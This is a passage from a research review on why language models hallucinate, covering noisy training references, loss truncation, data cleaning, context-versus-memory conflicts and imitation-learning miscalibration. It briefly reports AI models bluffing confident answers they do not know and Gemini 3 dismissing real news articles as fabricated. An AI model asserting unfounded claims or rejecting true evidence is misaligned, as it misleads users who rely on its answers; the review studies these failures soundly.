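The results in the extrinsic column fit the data explanation. About three-quarters of the references added information that was not in the article, and the models did so about as often or somewhat less. The intrinsic results are harder to explain this way, because all four models misrepresented the article more than twice as often as the journalists did. Maynez and colleagues attributed this to the models' poor grasp of the document as a whole.

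The additions also differed in accuracy. One article described how Zac Goldsmith became the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The reference correctly added that the election was in 2016. A summary from a model based on GPT-2 also included the correct year, but it gave his name as Zac Goldwin and described him as seeking the Labour nomination. Maynez and colleagues assumed that the journalists' additions were true, and found that over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were false. That figure may be a little high, because a summary counted as factual only if all three annotators agreed that it was.

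Pretraining made summaries more faithful. The pretrained Transformer started from the weights of BERT, a Google language model trained on a large body of general text. Its summaries were faithful 26.9% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the Transformer that started from random weights. Another 7.8% of the pretrained model's summaries were unfaithful but true, the highest share of any model. Both Transformers trained on the same references, so the references alone did not determine how often they hallucinated. However, this compares only two models. The GPT-2 model was also pretrained, but Maynez and colleagues left it out of the human evaluation because it did badly on automatic scores.

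### Why a few bad references matter

*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) argues that maximum-likelihood training prevents a model from ignoring occasional bad references as noise. This training minimises the log loss, −log p(y | x), averaged over all pairs of an input x and a reference y. The loss on a single reference grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero.

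Suppose that for some kind of article, nine references in ten are faithful and the tenth adds a weekday that the article does not mention. If a model adds a weekday with probability q, its average loss from this choice is

−0.9 log(1 − q) − 0.1 log q.

The loss is lowest, about 0.33, at q = 0.1. A model with q = 0.001 almost never adds a weekday, so it is more faithful, but its loss is 0.69. That is about twice as high, because of the tenth of the data that includes a weekday. At q = 0 the loss is infinite.

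A model can have a higher error rate than its data if it is too simple to represent good and bad references separately. Kang and Hashimoto illustrated this by fitting a single bell curve of fixed width to two clusters of points. If 80% of the points lie near 0 and 20% near 15, minimizing log loss puts the curve's centre at 3, where there are no points. No decoding method can repair that, because even the most probable output is bad.

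They preferred a measure called total variation distance, which reflects how well the best possible classifier could tell a model's outputs from the references. In the weekday example, a model with q = 0 is only 0.1 away from the data by this measure. Total variation is hard to optimise directly, so they proposed to keep log loss and drop the references on which it is highest. If a fraction c of the data is removed, the distance d between the model p̂ and the full data satisfies

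d² ≤ ½ KL(pₜ ‖ p̂) + 2c + c²,

where KL(pₜ ‖ p̂) measures how badly the model fits the remaining data pₜ. With q = 0 and c = 0.1, the model fits the remaining references perfectly, so the first term is zero and d is at most 0.46. That is a loose limit on a true distance of 0.1, but the corresponding limit from ordinary log loss is infinite.

Loss truncation works only if the bad references are the ones with high loss. Kang and Hashimoto checked 300 headlines from Gigaword, a news dataset used to train models to write a headline from the start of an article, and found that 35% contained new facts, such as "Thursday" in a headline about a Microsoft release. The average loss was 34.3 for these headlines and 20.5 for the rest.

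The procedure starts with ordinary training on all the data, because losses are not very informative at first and the model can learn grammar even from a bad reference. It then tracks recent losses and skips every example whose loss is above a cutoff. On Gigaword, it skipped the 60% of examples with the highest losses. It therefore discarded at least 25 sound headlines for every 100 in the dataset, if the sample of 300 was representative.

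Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information appeared in the article. Loss truncation scored 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and, for ordinary training, 3.51 with beam search and 2.96 with plain sampling. It could beat the human headlines because many of them contained unsupported facts. But Kang and Hashimoto combined truncation with a new decoding step, in which the model generated many headlines and picked one at random from the most probable 10%, so the ratings do not show how much of the gain came from each change.

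The method did less well elsewhere. Flores and Cohan tried it on five datasets and counted outputs with a name, date or number that was missing from the input. On medical summaries the share fell from 69.3% to 42.7%, but on XSum it fell only from 76.9% to 72.6%. Noisy references had slightly higher losses than clean ones after a round of training, but the two groups overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them. The XSum test was also hard because the starting model had already trained on XSum and had presumably learned to add unsupported details.

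A high loss can also mean that many continuations were acceptable. Li and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the model's predictions and a vector that puts all the probability on the reference token, because this distance also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose the reference token has a probability of 0.01. If one other token has the remaining 0.99, the model strongly favors one alternative, and the distance is 1.40. If 99 other tokens have 0.01 each, the distance is 0.99, although the loss is the same. On Kang and Hashimoto's 300 headlines, this distance separated unsupported tokens from the others more clearly than loss did.

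### Do models hallucinate more than their data?

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, compared data and models directly. They used three collections of conversations in which one person receives a passage of background knowledge and is supposed to draw on it. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the passage is a snippet from Wikipedia. Two linguists judged 200 human responses from each collection and 200 responses from each of three models that had trained on it. These are the shares that were wholly or partly hallucinated:

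| Responses by | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

These figures can include true statements, because Dziri and colleagues counted anything the passage did not support as a hallucination. They also counted opinions, feelings and personal experiences, which made up at least half of the human hallucinations in every collection. A person who says "I love surfing" in a chat about surfing is hardly hallucinating in the everyday sense, but a model that learns to say it is making a false claim.

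GPT-2 hallucinated 15 to 19 percentage points more often than the people whose responses it was trained on. A model that imitated them perfectly would have hallucinated at the same rate, so the data cannot be the whole cause. The evidence is weaker for DoHA, which processes the passage and the conversation separately. It exceeded the human rate by 6.5 points on Wizard of Wikipedia, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 responses per group.

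CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with added control tokens that steer it towards objective statements supported by the passage. On Wizard of Wikipedia it hallucinated far less than people did, so a model's hallucination rate can be lower than the rate in its training data. However, 42% of its responses were uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of human responses. It often copied large parts of the passage whether or not they fitted the conversation. On the other two collections it hallucinated about as often as people and was still much less cooperative.

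Dziri and colleagues suggested several possible causes for the amplification, including exposure bias, the sensitivity of log loss to noise, random sampling, and biases from pretraining on internet text. They left testing these to future work.

Sampling could also have amplified hallucination by favouring whatever is most common, though they did not discuss this. They used nucleus sampling with p = 0.6. Suppose a model has learned that 62% of replies begin with "I" and go on to a personal story. "I" alone reaches the 0.6 threshold, so the model would begin every reply that way. The effect would be weaker in real replies, which involve many smaller choices, but even a model that had learned the data perfectly could produce hallucinations more often than they occur in the data.

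### What cleaning the data achieved

The most direct test is to remove the bad references and train again, which worked best for narrow, recognisable errors. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found that 43.0% of a model's reports cited earlier reports that it had never seen. Deleting such sentences from the training data and retraining from scratch cut these hallucinations by 99.8%, so the data explained almost all of them. A measure of clinical accuracy also fell by 4.0%.

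Another study found a similarly large improvement, but mostly in omissions rather than hallucinations. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) used restaurant descriptions that people had written from lists of facts. Correcting the lists to match the descriptions cut one system's errors by 97%, from 4.27% to 0.12% of the facts. Nearly all the original errors were omissions, and added facts fell only from 0.14% to 0.10%.

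*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) cleaned a much wider range of errors. Crowd workers edited Wizard of Wikipedia, changing 84.7% of the knowledgeable speaker's responses. Where the original speaker had claimed to love surfing, the edited response said that a bot cannot surf and gave a fact about the sport. In a sample of 500 edited responses, only 5.6% were hallucinated.

Human judges found hallucinations in 55.8% of responses from T5, a pretrained Google model, after it was trained on the original conversations, and in 23.2% after it was trained on the edited ones. Using loss truncation with the original data reduced the rate only to 42.5%. Even after training on the edited data, T5 produced hallucinations about four times as often as they appeared in that data. *ToTTo* (2020) had reported a similar result with tables. Annotators carefully cleaned the references, but the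 best models were still significantly less faithful than those references.

Besides removing errors, FaithDial's editors were instructed to admit ignorance whenever the passage did not contain the answer. The best model trained on their data handled 83.2% of unanswerable questions properly, compared with 33.3% for a loss-truncated model trained on the original data. The two models also differed in their training objective, so the data may not explain the whole difference. But the original references contained few examples of abstention for a model to imitate.

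Deleting unsupported reference text gave mixed results. Flores and Cohan removed sentences with unsupported names, dates or numbers from the references for a set of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the share of outputs with such errors fell from 68.1% to 32.0%. On XSum, they removed every example with an unsupported entity, almost half the dataset, and the share fell only from 76.9% to 69.3%. Here too, they started with a model already trained on the uncleaned XSum, so this is weak evidence that the remaining errors had another cause.

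### Larger models and newer data

Large pretrained models need far fewer references, so it is practical to clean them carefully. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, had two medical experts check 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital. They found 286 facts that the accompanying notes did not support. Most were probably not mistakes, since the doctors knew things that were not in that section of the notes. The team removed or replaced these facts by hand.

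Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, made 2.60 unsupported statements per summary after training on the 100 original examples and 1.55 after training on the cleaned ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 made 0.70 with five original examples in its prompt, 0.40 with five cleaned examples and 0.45 with none. Each figure comes from only 20 patients, so the differences between GPT-4's results may be noise. Still, GPT-4, the stronger model, was more faithful with no examples than Llama 2 was after training on cleaned ones.

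News summarization provides similar evidence. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), human judges rated the faithfulness of XSum summaries. An Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters scored 0.70 after seeing five examples, while Brio, a specialised summariser trained on the dataset, scored 0.58. The Anthropic model may have done better because it had less exposure to noisy references, but the two systems also differed in other ways.

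Bad references are still a problem when another model writes them. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) traced four errors by a small fine-tuned model to its training data, which Google's Gemini had generated. For example, the small model invented a degree at Stanford after training on answers that described nonexistent degrees at other universities. Four errors are too few to estimate how common this is.

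Accurate references are not necessarily the best training data for questions a model answers from memory. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) trained three models with about 7 billion parameters to write about people, plots and medical terms. It compared training on human-written reference text with training on each model's own text, after a small classifier had used the model's internal states to remove claims it classified as false. On biographies, Mistral's statements were factual 29.6% of the time before this training, 54.9% after training on the human text, and 76.6% after training on its own filtered text. The two trained versions declined to answer about equally often and gave answers of similar length, so saying less does not explain the gap between them.

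Accurate references could even do harm. The share of Llama 2's claims about plots that were supported fell from 47.4% to 25.8% after it was trained on human-written plot summaries. One likely reason is that the summaries contained facts the model did not know, so it learned to state things without knowing them. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) supports this explanation. Filtering out training examples that were unfamiliar to the model reduced hallucination, whereas selecting examples for quality could leave unfamiliar facts in and encourage hallucination.

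On this evidence, whether a reference causes hallucination depends on what the model knows as well as on what the reference says. The plot summaries would pass a fact-check of every sentence, but training on them would still teach Llama 2 to make things up.

*PretrainRL* (2026) attributes factual hallucination to next-token training on unevenly distributed data, not to errors in the data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) likewise argues that models would make errors even if their training text had none.

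Data can also reduce faithfulness without containing unsupported claims. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), removing safety examples from the later stages of training made a model more faithful to its source texts overall. Most of the improvement was on safety topics, and faithfulness fell slightly on questions of capability. The safety examples were meant to change the model's behavior, and a check for unsupported facts would have given no reason to remove them.

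## Why do models answer from memory when the text in front of them says otherwise?

Even with clean references, a model can ignore its input and answer from its parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights. Researchers call a disagreement between the input and this knowledge a knowledge conflict. Many developers connect a model to a search system, partly so that it can give current answers without retraining, but this only works if the model uses the documents the search finds.

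### Editing a passage to create a conflict

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) edited passages to contradict what a model had memorized. One passage said that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in World War I, and the model still answered Germany.

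Each question came with a passage that contained the answer. Software picked out the answers that were people, dates, numbers, organisations or places, and replaced every mention of the answer with another of the same type, drawn at random from the dataset. The replacements damaged some of the text. Human graders found 84% of the edited passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. They picked out the new answer in 82% of the edited passages, and the original answer in 91% of the originals.

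Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If p_o is the share of edited passages for which it repeats the original answer, and p_s the share for which it gives the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

In one test, the model gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47% of the time, so M = 17 / 64, or about 27%. M leaves out the other 36% of answers, which matched neither.

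Models trained on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, gave the memorised answer for up to 20% of edited passages. For models trained on NewsQA, which asks about news articles, the figure reached 75%. Much of this memorisation seems to have come from the question-answering training examples. One model trained on Natural Questions had a memorisation ratio of 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in its training set, but only 1.5% on those whose answers had not.

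The ratio also rose with model size. On questions with familiar answers, it went from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Part of this increase may reflect how much each model had memorised. A small model can answer the original question by reading the passage, and if it hasn't memorised the answer, it can't repeat that answer from memory when the passage changes.

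### Why training favoured memory

Ignoring the passage often helped these models during training, because the search system supplied only one passage per question, and often a poor one. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) found that in a similar set-up, the passage contained the answer for only 48.5% of questions. When the passage lacked the answer, models were still trained to give the reference answer, which they could produce only from memory.

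Chen and colleagues then trained models that read several passages at once, so that the answer was more often somewhere in the text. They tested each one on a single edited passage from Natural Questions:

| Passages per question in training | Questions with the answer in those passages | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 86.8% | 0.4% |
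| 100 | 88.7% | 1.5% |

Every model received the same amount of text at test time, so the difference must come from training. The model trained on 100 passages had a ratio of 3.6% when it also received 100 edited passages in the test, and 8.5% on a second dataset.

However, a model can rely on the text without understanding it. Chen and colleagues also negated statements such as "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East," and the models still tended to return the old answer with high confidence. When passages disagreed, the models were more likely to give the answer that matched their memory.

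Longpre and colleagues tried a more direct fix, adding edited passages to the training data with the substitute as the correct answer. This enlarged the training set by about a quarter. The memorisation ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions and from 9.3% to 0.6% on NewsQA, which this model had not trained on. Accuracy on unedited passages rose on unfamiliar material, from 21.4% to 25.8% on NewsQA and from 32.9% to 40.0% on Natural Questions with new answers. It fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions, perhaps because the model had previously answered some of them from memory.

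### Asking for both answers

A developer may not want to suppress memory altogether. *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. Some training passages were ordinary, some were edited, and others were empty or irrelevant. When the passage was empty or irrelevant, the correct passage-based answer was "unanswerable".

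On edited passages, the model's passage-based answer was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a model with ordinary training. Accuracy on unedited passages fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 78.1%. Training on edited passages also improved abstention. Given an irrelevant passage, the model correctly replied "unanswerable" 99.5% of the time, compared with 35.6% for a version trained without edited passages. That version's training data included no cases where the passage and memory gave different answers, and it often gave its memorised answer as both the passage-based and the memory-based answer.

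The model still did not fully separate its memory from the passage. When the passage was edited to credit Robert Remak with founding psychoanalysis, the model gave "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak" as both its memory-based and its passage-based answer. The memory-based answer was right 31% of the time with an empty passage and 45% with an edited one, although the passage should have made no difference. Neeman and colleagues suggest that the model was using hints from the rest of the text.

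### Newer models usually follow the text

Swapping Germany for Taiwan replaces a truth with a falsehood, but people normally give a model documents to correct or update it. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) therefore took questions that models got wrong from memory and gave the models real documents containing the right answer. Across six datasets, Llama 2 7B and two models from the French company Mistral repeated their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. They switched to a different wrong answer much more often, about 21% of the time for Llama 2.

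Models were most likely to stick with a wrong answer from memory when that answer also appeared in the document. Asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, one model answered Beyoncé from memory. It kept that answer when given a document that named Coldplay as the headliner and mentioned Beyoncé as a guest. Kortukov and colleagues then added each model's wrong answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, this raised the rate at which Llama 2 repeated its error from 1.4% to 12.5%.

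Commercial models now mainly make the opposite error, following a wrong document when their own memory is right. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on questions where only one of the two was right. GPT-4o kept its own wrong answer over a correct document 4% of the time, but gave up its own correct answer for a wrong document's 61% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus, the figures were 4% and 31%.

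*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a false answer 98% to 99% of the time when a single sentence stating it came before the question. GPT-5.5 could answer only 62% of these questions correctly from memory, so in many cases it replaced one wrong answer with another, but the rate was just as high for the best-known facts. The rate fell to about 85% for GPT-5.5 and Claude when the conversation already contained the model's own answer.

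The instruction had a much larger effect. All three models followed the document every time when told to use only the document. They followed it only 6% to 12% of the time when the prompt told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. Canedo (2026) found in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* that an instruction can suppress memory even when there is no text to use instead. With no facts in the prompt, six recent models scored 0.299 on a scale from 0 to 1 when free to use what they knew, and 0.035 when told to use only the provided facts.

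Instructions do not always work this well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from memory. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the accompanying passage agreed with its memory and 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. Sun and colleagues used whole passages, while Jeripity Venkata used single sentences with an explicit warning. Either difference might explain why GPT-5.2 did so much worse than GPT-5.5. Memory also interfered when Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage made implausible claims than when it matched the model's memory.

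It is hard to say how much a model relies on memory in general, because this can change with the wording of the question. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open-weight models and found that rewording the question could change how often a model gave the memorised answer by 80 percentage points or more. Larger models still relied on memory more, but post-training increased that reliance in some model families and reduced it in others.

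A current model can still reject true text. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025 and showed it news articles as proof. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model called the articles fabricated. Its training data ended in 2024, and according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it accepted the date once it had internet access. This is a single anecdote, but the post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case, in which the model was editing a nonfiction newsletter about recent events and, in its written reasoning, treated it as fiction set in 2025.

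### When memory deserves more weight

Someone who read that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 would probably suspect a misprint. A model that answers "Germany" contradicts the edited passage but is factually correct. That answer is clearly a mistake if the user asked what the passage says, but arguably the better one if the user wanted to know about the war.

To some extent, models resist a text more when it is less plausible, as a good judge of sources would. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number in the text with a name or place, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug. The right answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to 45 mg when the document listed 45 mg, but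 went back to 20 mg when the document listed 300 mg. Models were also more likely to adopt a document's answer when they had given their own a low probability.

Some resistance to the supplied text is useful because real documents often disagree. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) collected Google's top ten results for unambiguous factual questions and found that, for about 25% of the questions, the results supported more than one answer. A model that followed every document could not answer these questions consistently.

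### Is this the same problem as inventing facts?

In a knowledge conflict, the model has two candidate answers, one from memory and one from the document in front of it. Hallucination usually has a different cause. A model that invents a minor politician's birthplace may have no information about it, and a good document would help.

A conflict between the passage and the model's memory can also lead the model to make up an answer. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 cases in which the model gave neither the original answer nor the substitute, and in nearly half it made up an answer that was not in the passage. In one example, the model correctly translated "El Pollo Loco" as "the crazy chicken", but after the passage was edited to say the name means "Chile", it answered "the oiled bird".

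A false answer taken from the prompt is not necessarily dishonest, either. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. When the model repeated them, it almost always cited the prompt in its reasoning or its answer. Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal activations into words, and terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often than when the prompt contained no false facts. The activations seem to reflect the conflict even when the answer follows the prompt.

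The success of targeted training favours the defect explanation for this kind of hallucination. Training on better passages, or on a modest number of edited ones, nearly eliminated the reliance on memory without changing the architecture or the maximum-likelihood objective. Later work also points to the data. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a finding by Goyal and colleagues that models rely more on memory after fine-tuning on many questions they can already answer. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three common instruction datasets depend on text supplied by the user, and this scarcity may teach models to give that text less weight.

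This evidence also fits the weakest alignment claim, that the training target differed from what users wanted. The developers wanted answers based on the passage, but training rewarded the reference answer whether or not the passage contained it.

Training on edited passages does not make a model more truthful in general. In that training, the answer counted as correct for the World War I question is "Taiwan", because it matches the edited passage. A model can get every such example right by copying the passage, and GPT-4o's main failing in *ClashEval* was that it copied too readily.

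The repair also doesn't show whether models have a general tendency to assert things, since most of these tests required an answer, and a model can give one by either copying the passage or reciting from memory. Neeman and colleagues taught their model to abstain, but only in its passage-based answer. In training, the model always had to name something in its memory-based answer, whether or not it had the information.

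## Does imitating people teach a model to assert what it does not know?

Leo Gao (2021) argued in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* that a model trained to imitate people would state things it does not know, even if every training reference were true and the model never ignored its input. Behaviour cloning, or imitation training, teaches a model to give high probability to whatever a human demonstrator did. The demonstrator acts on what she knows, and the model copies the action without having that knowledge. If Gao is right, the fault lies in the training objective, and correcting errors in the data would not remove it.

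### Guessing, then acting as if one had looked

Imagine a demonstrator who answers questions about novels she has read. When a question asks for the author, she gives a name without hedging, because she has no reason to hedge. The model sees the question and her answer but not her reading. If it does not know the author, the best it can do is spread its probability over the names she might give. Let h stand for what she knows and the model does not, and x for what she writes. The model's prediction averages over the possibilities:

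P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h).

Drawing an answer from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a value of h at random and then writing what she would write if h were true. In effect, the output contains a guess at the missing information, written as confidently as if the model had observed it. This distribution is the best prediction of what she would write, because any other would have a higher expected log loss, but it causes problems when someone takes the prediction as an answer.

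Gao's own example was about asking for help. A person with plenty of common sense rarely asks about common-sense matters, so the model learns to ask just as rarely, even if it needs to ask far more often. The missing ingredient can also be a skill. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic seldom reaches for a calculator, and a model that is worse at arithmetic will copy that too. (The reverse can happen as well. A model that knows more than the demonstrator will look up things it has no need to look up.)

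A developer could in theory give the model everything the demonstrator knew. Gao thought this impractical because so much of what people know in an interaction is implicit. A model that lacks some of this knowledge also fills the gap without any sign that something is missing.

### One question with four candidate answers

Suppose a model gives four possible authors of a novel probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and that these probabilities are calibrated, so the leading candidate is right on 40% of questions like this one, the second on 30%, and so on. The demonstrators always knew the author and always named one.

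If the model samples its answer, it is right with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, so it is wrong 70% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely name and is wrong 60% of the time. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.5 keeps the top two names and is wrong about 64% of the time. No decoder that chooses among the names can get below 60%. Always saying "I don't know" would eliminate the wrong answers along with the right ones, but the demonstrators never said it.

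The probabilities in this example are as good as the model's knowledge allows, but its assertions are much worse. "The author is A" reads the same whether the model gave A a probability of 40% or 99%. At 40%, a reader who takes the sentence at face value will be wrong more often than not. A calibrated assertion would express the uncertainty, for instance by saying that A is the most likely author but that someone else probably wrote it. Maximum-likelihood training rewards calibrated probabilities for what a person would write next. It produces calibrated assertions only if people's wording happens to match what the model knows.

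Adding some demonstrators who don't know the answer does not solve the problem. If 5% of demonstrators answer such questions with "I don't know", the model learns to write it about 5% of the time, even though its best guess is right only 40% of the time. It abstains as often as the demonstrators lack the answer, however often it lacks the answer itself. This explains why GPT-3 rarely expresses ignorance better than the claim that people rarely write "I don't know" online, since people may write it often, but about things they themselves don't know.

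### A noisy reference has the same structure

The journalist who reported the job cuts at Boots knew a number and a city that the article did not give. A summariser trained on many article-summary pairs with such gaps picks a plausible number and city and states them as news. The mismatch between article and summary, which text-generation researchers called noise, is therefore one case of a demonstrator knowing more than the model.

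A reference text is easier to correct when the model is given an article than when it answers from memory. With an article, an editor can compare the two and delete anything the article doesn't contain. When the model answers from memory, the editor would have to compare the reference with the model's weights, which nobody can read like an article. The corrections would also vary between models, since the same true sentence may be within one model's knowledge but not another's.

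Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-2 added unsupported details more often than the people it imitated, so imitation does not explain everything about references.

### Mistaking one's own guess for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model that imitates an expert can guess and then be certain that its guess is right. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box. In recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize, so a model trained on them correctly learns that opened boxes contain prizes. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that the prize will be inside, although the chance is only one in two.

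The mistake is to treat its own choice a as though the expert had made it. If θ is the location of the prize, the two predictions are

P(prize | a) = 1 and P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = ½.

The notation do(a) means that the choice came from outside the recorded process, without the expert's information, so it gives the model no evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error a self-delusion.

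Once a language model has written that A is the author, that name becomes part of the text it continues, just like the words the user typed. In human writing, a name stated without hedging is good evidence that the writer knew it, so the model continues as if A were the author. This may be part of why GPT-4 supported its claim that 9677 is not prime with an invented factorisation.

Self-delusion resembles exposure bias in that a model makes mistakes by continuing its own output. Exposure bias matters less as the model gets better at predicting the demonstrator, but greater capability and more data don't remove self-delusion as long as the demonstrator's reasons stay hidden. Self-delusion does little harm when the rest of the text reveals those reasons.

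Ortega and colleagues also simulated an expert playing five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. They ran an imitator for twenty rounds, three times treating its own past choices as the expert's and three times treating them as its own. It settled on a wrong machine in two of the first three runs, but ended up mostly on the best machine in all of the other three. So few runs only illustrate the point, but the mathematics does not depend on them. As a remedy, the researchers proposed having the expert say what he would have done in the situations the model gets itself into, which requires an expert on hand during training.

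### From web text to assistants

Gao had GPT-2 and GPT-3 in mind, which imitate whatever is on the web. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to supervised fine-tuning in a 2023 talk. As The Decoder reported, he described a model's knowledge as a graph of facts and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers from it. If the model already knows the genre of *Star Wars*, training on the question and the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches it to report what it knows. If it has never come across the Han Solo film, training on the answer "Solo" teaches it to answer anyway. Training on wrong answers can also teach a model to withhold what it knows.

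Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, wrote out Schulman's argument and limited it to questions that a model must answer from memory. When the model does not know the reference answer, it may simply memorise it, which is harmless but not very useful, because fine-tuning is supposed to affect questions outside the training set. Or it may generalise and learn to make something up. Goldberg concluded that supervised training "teaches the model to lie". "Lie" is too strong and "bluff" would be closer, since a liar believes something other than what he says and this model may have no belief on the matter.

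Both men saw the same problem in training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, a practice that was then becoming popular. The small model has to reproduce facts that ChatGPT had learned but the small model had not. Goldberg added that the small model may also learn to abstain on questions it could answer but ChatGPT could not.

Some commenters on Goldberg's post doubted his argument. One pointed out that in OpenAI's comparison for InstructGPT, the supervised model hallucinated less than the one trained with RLHF. Another thought the argument made sense only if fine-tuning adjusts a small part of the network and leaves the stored facts alone. If it adjusts all the weights, the model may learn that the film is called *Solo*, as it would have in pretraining.

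### What happens when fine-tuning teaches new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different prompts and collected 170 answers per question, 10 by greedy decoding and 160 by sampling. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. The classification seems sound, because even after fine-tuning the models answered no more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

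They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on held-back questions peaked, it had learned few of them, and leaving them out of the dataset made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and the more there were, the worse it did on new questions. A simple formula summarised the runs:

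accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where accuracy is a percentage and K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, as shares of the dataset. With a half-and-half dataset, a model that has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6%. Once it has learned everything, it should score about 36.4%.

Accuracy fell even on facts the model had known well. After training only on unknown facts, it answered 95.6% of the best-known test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers with no basis in its knowledge.

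The commenter was right that fine-tuning can teach the fact, but the model became less reliable as it learned. This only partly fits Gao and Goldberg's prediction that a model would bluff on questions it cannot answer, because much of the decline was on questions it could answer. Every training example also came with an answer. The model trained on the half-and-half dataset answered every test question, and a model trained only on known facts would presumably have done the same. If so, the unknown facts could not have made the model more prone to answer.

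Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for another cause. They reproduced the effect in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, where accuracy on well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned new ones. They then trained the model on invented facts with different kinds of names. Facts about place-like names did more damage as their number grew, while even a million facts about random identifiers did almost none. After learning that the fictional "Bergadena" is in Greece, for example, the model made errors about real cities such as Milan. If the model were learning a habit of answering without any basis, any unknown fact should have done similar damage.

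Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a main driver of the decline is interference, in which new facts overwrite old ones that the network stores in a similar way. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a compatible finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. However, a habit learned on questions about "Loc_fcfb42" might not carry over to questions about ordinary cities, because they look so different. But two remedies also suggest that the new facts themselves cause the decline. Updating only the attention layers let the model learn the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. Penalising the model for moving away from its earlier predictions let it learn nearly all the new facts and limited the loss to about 2 percentage points.

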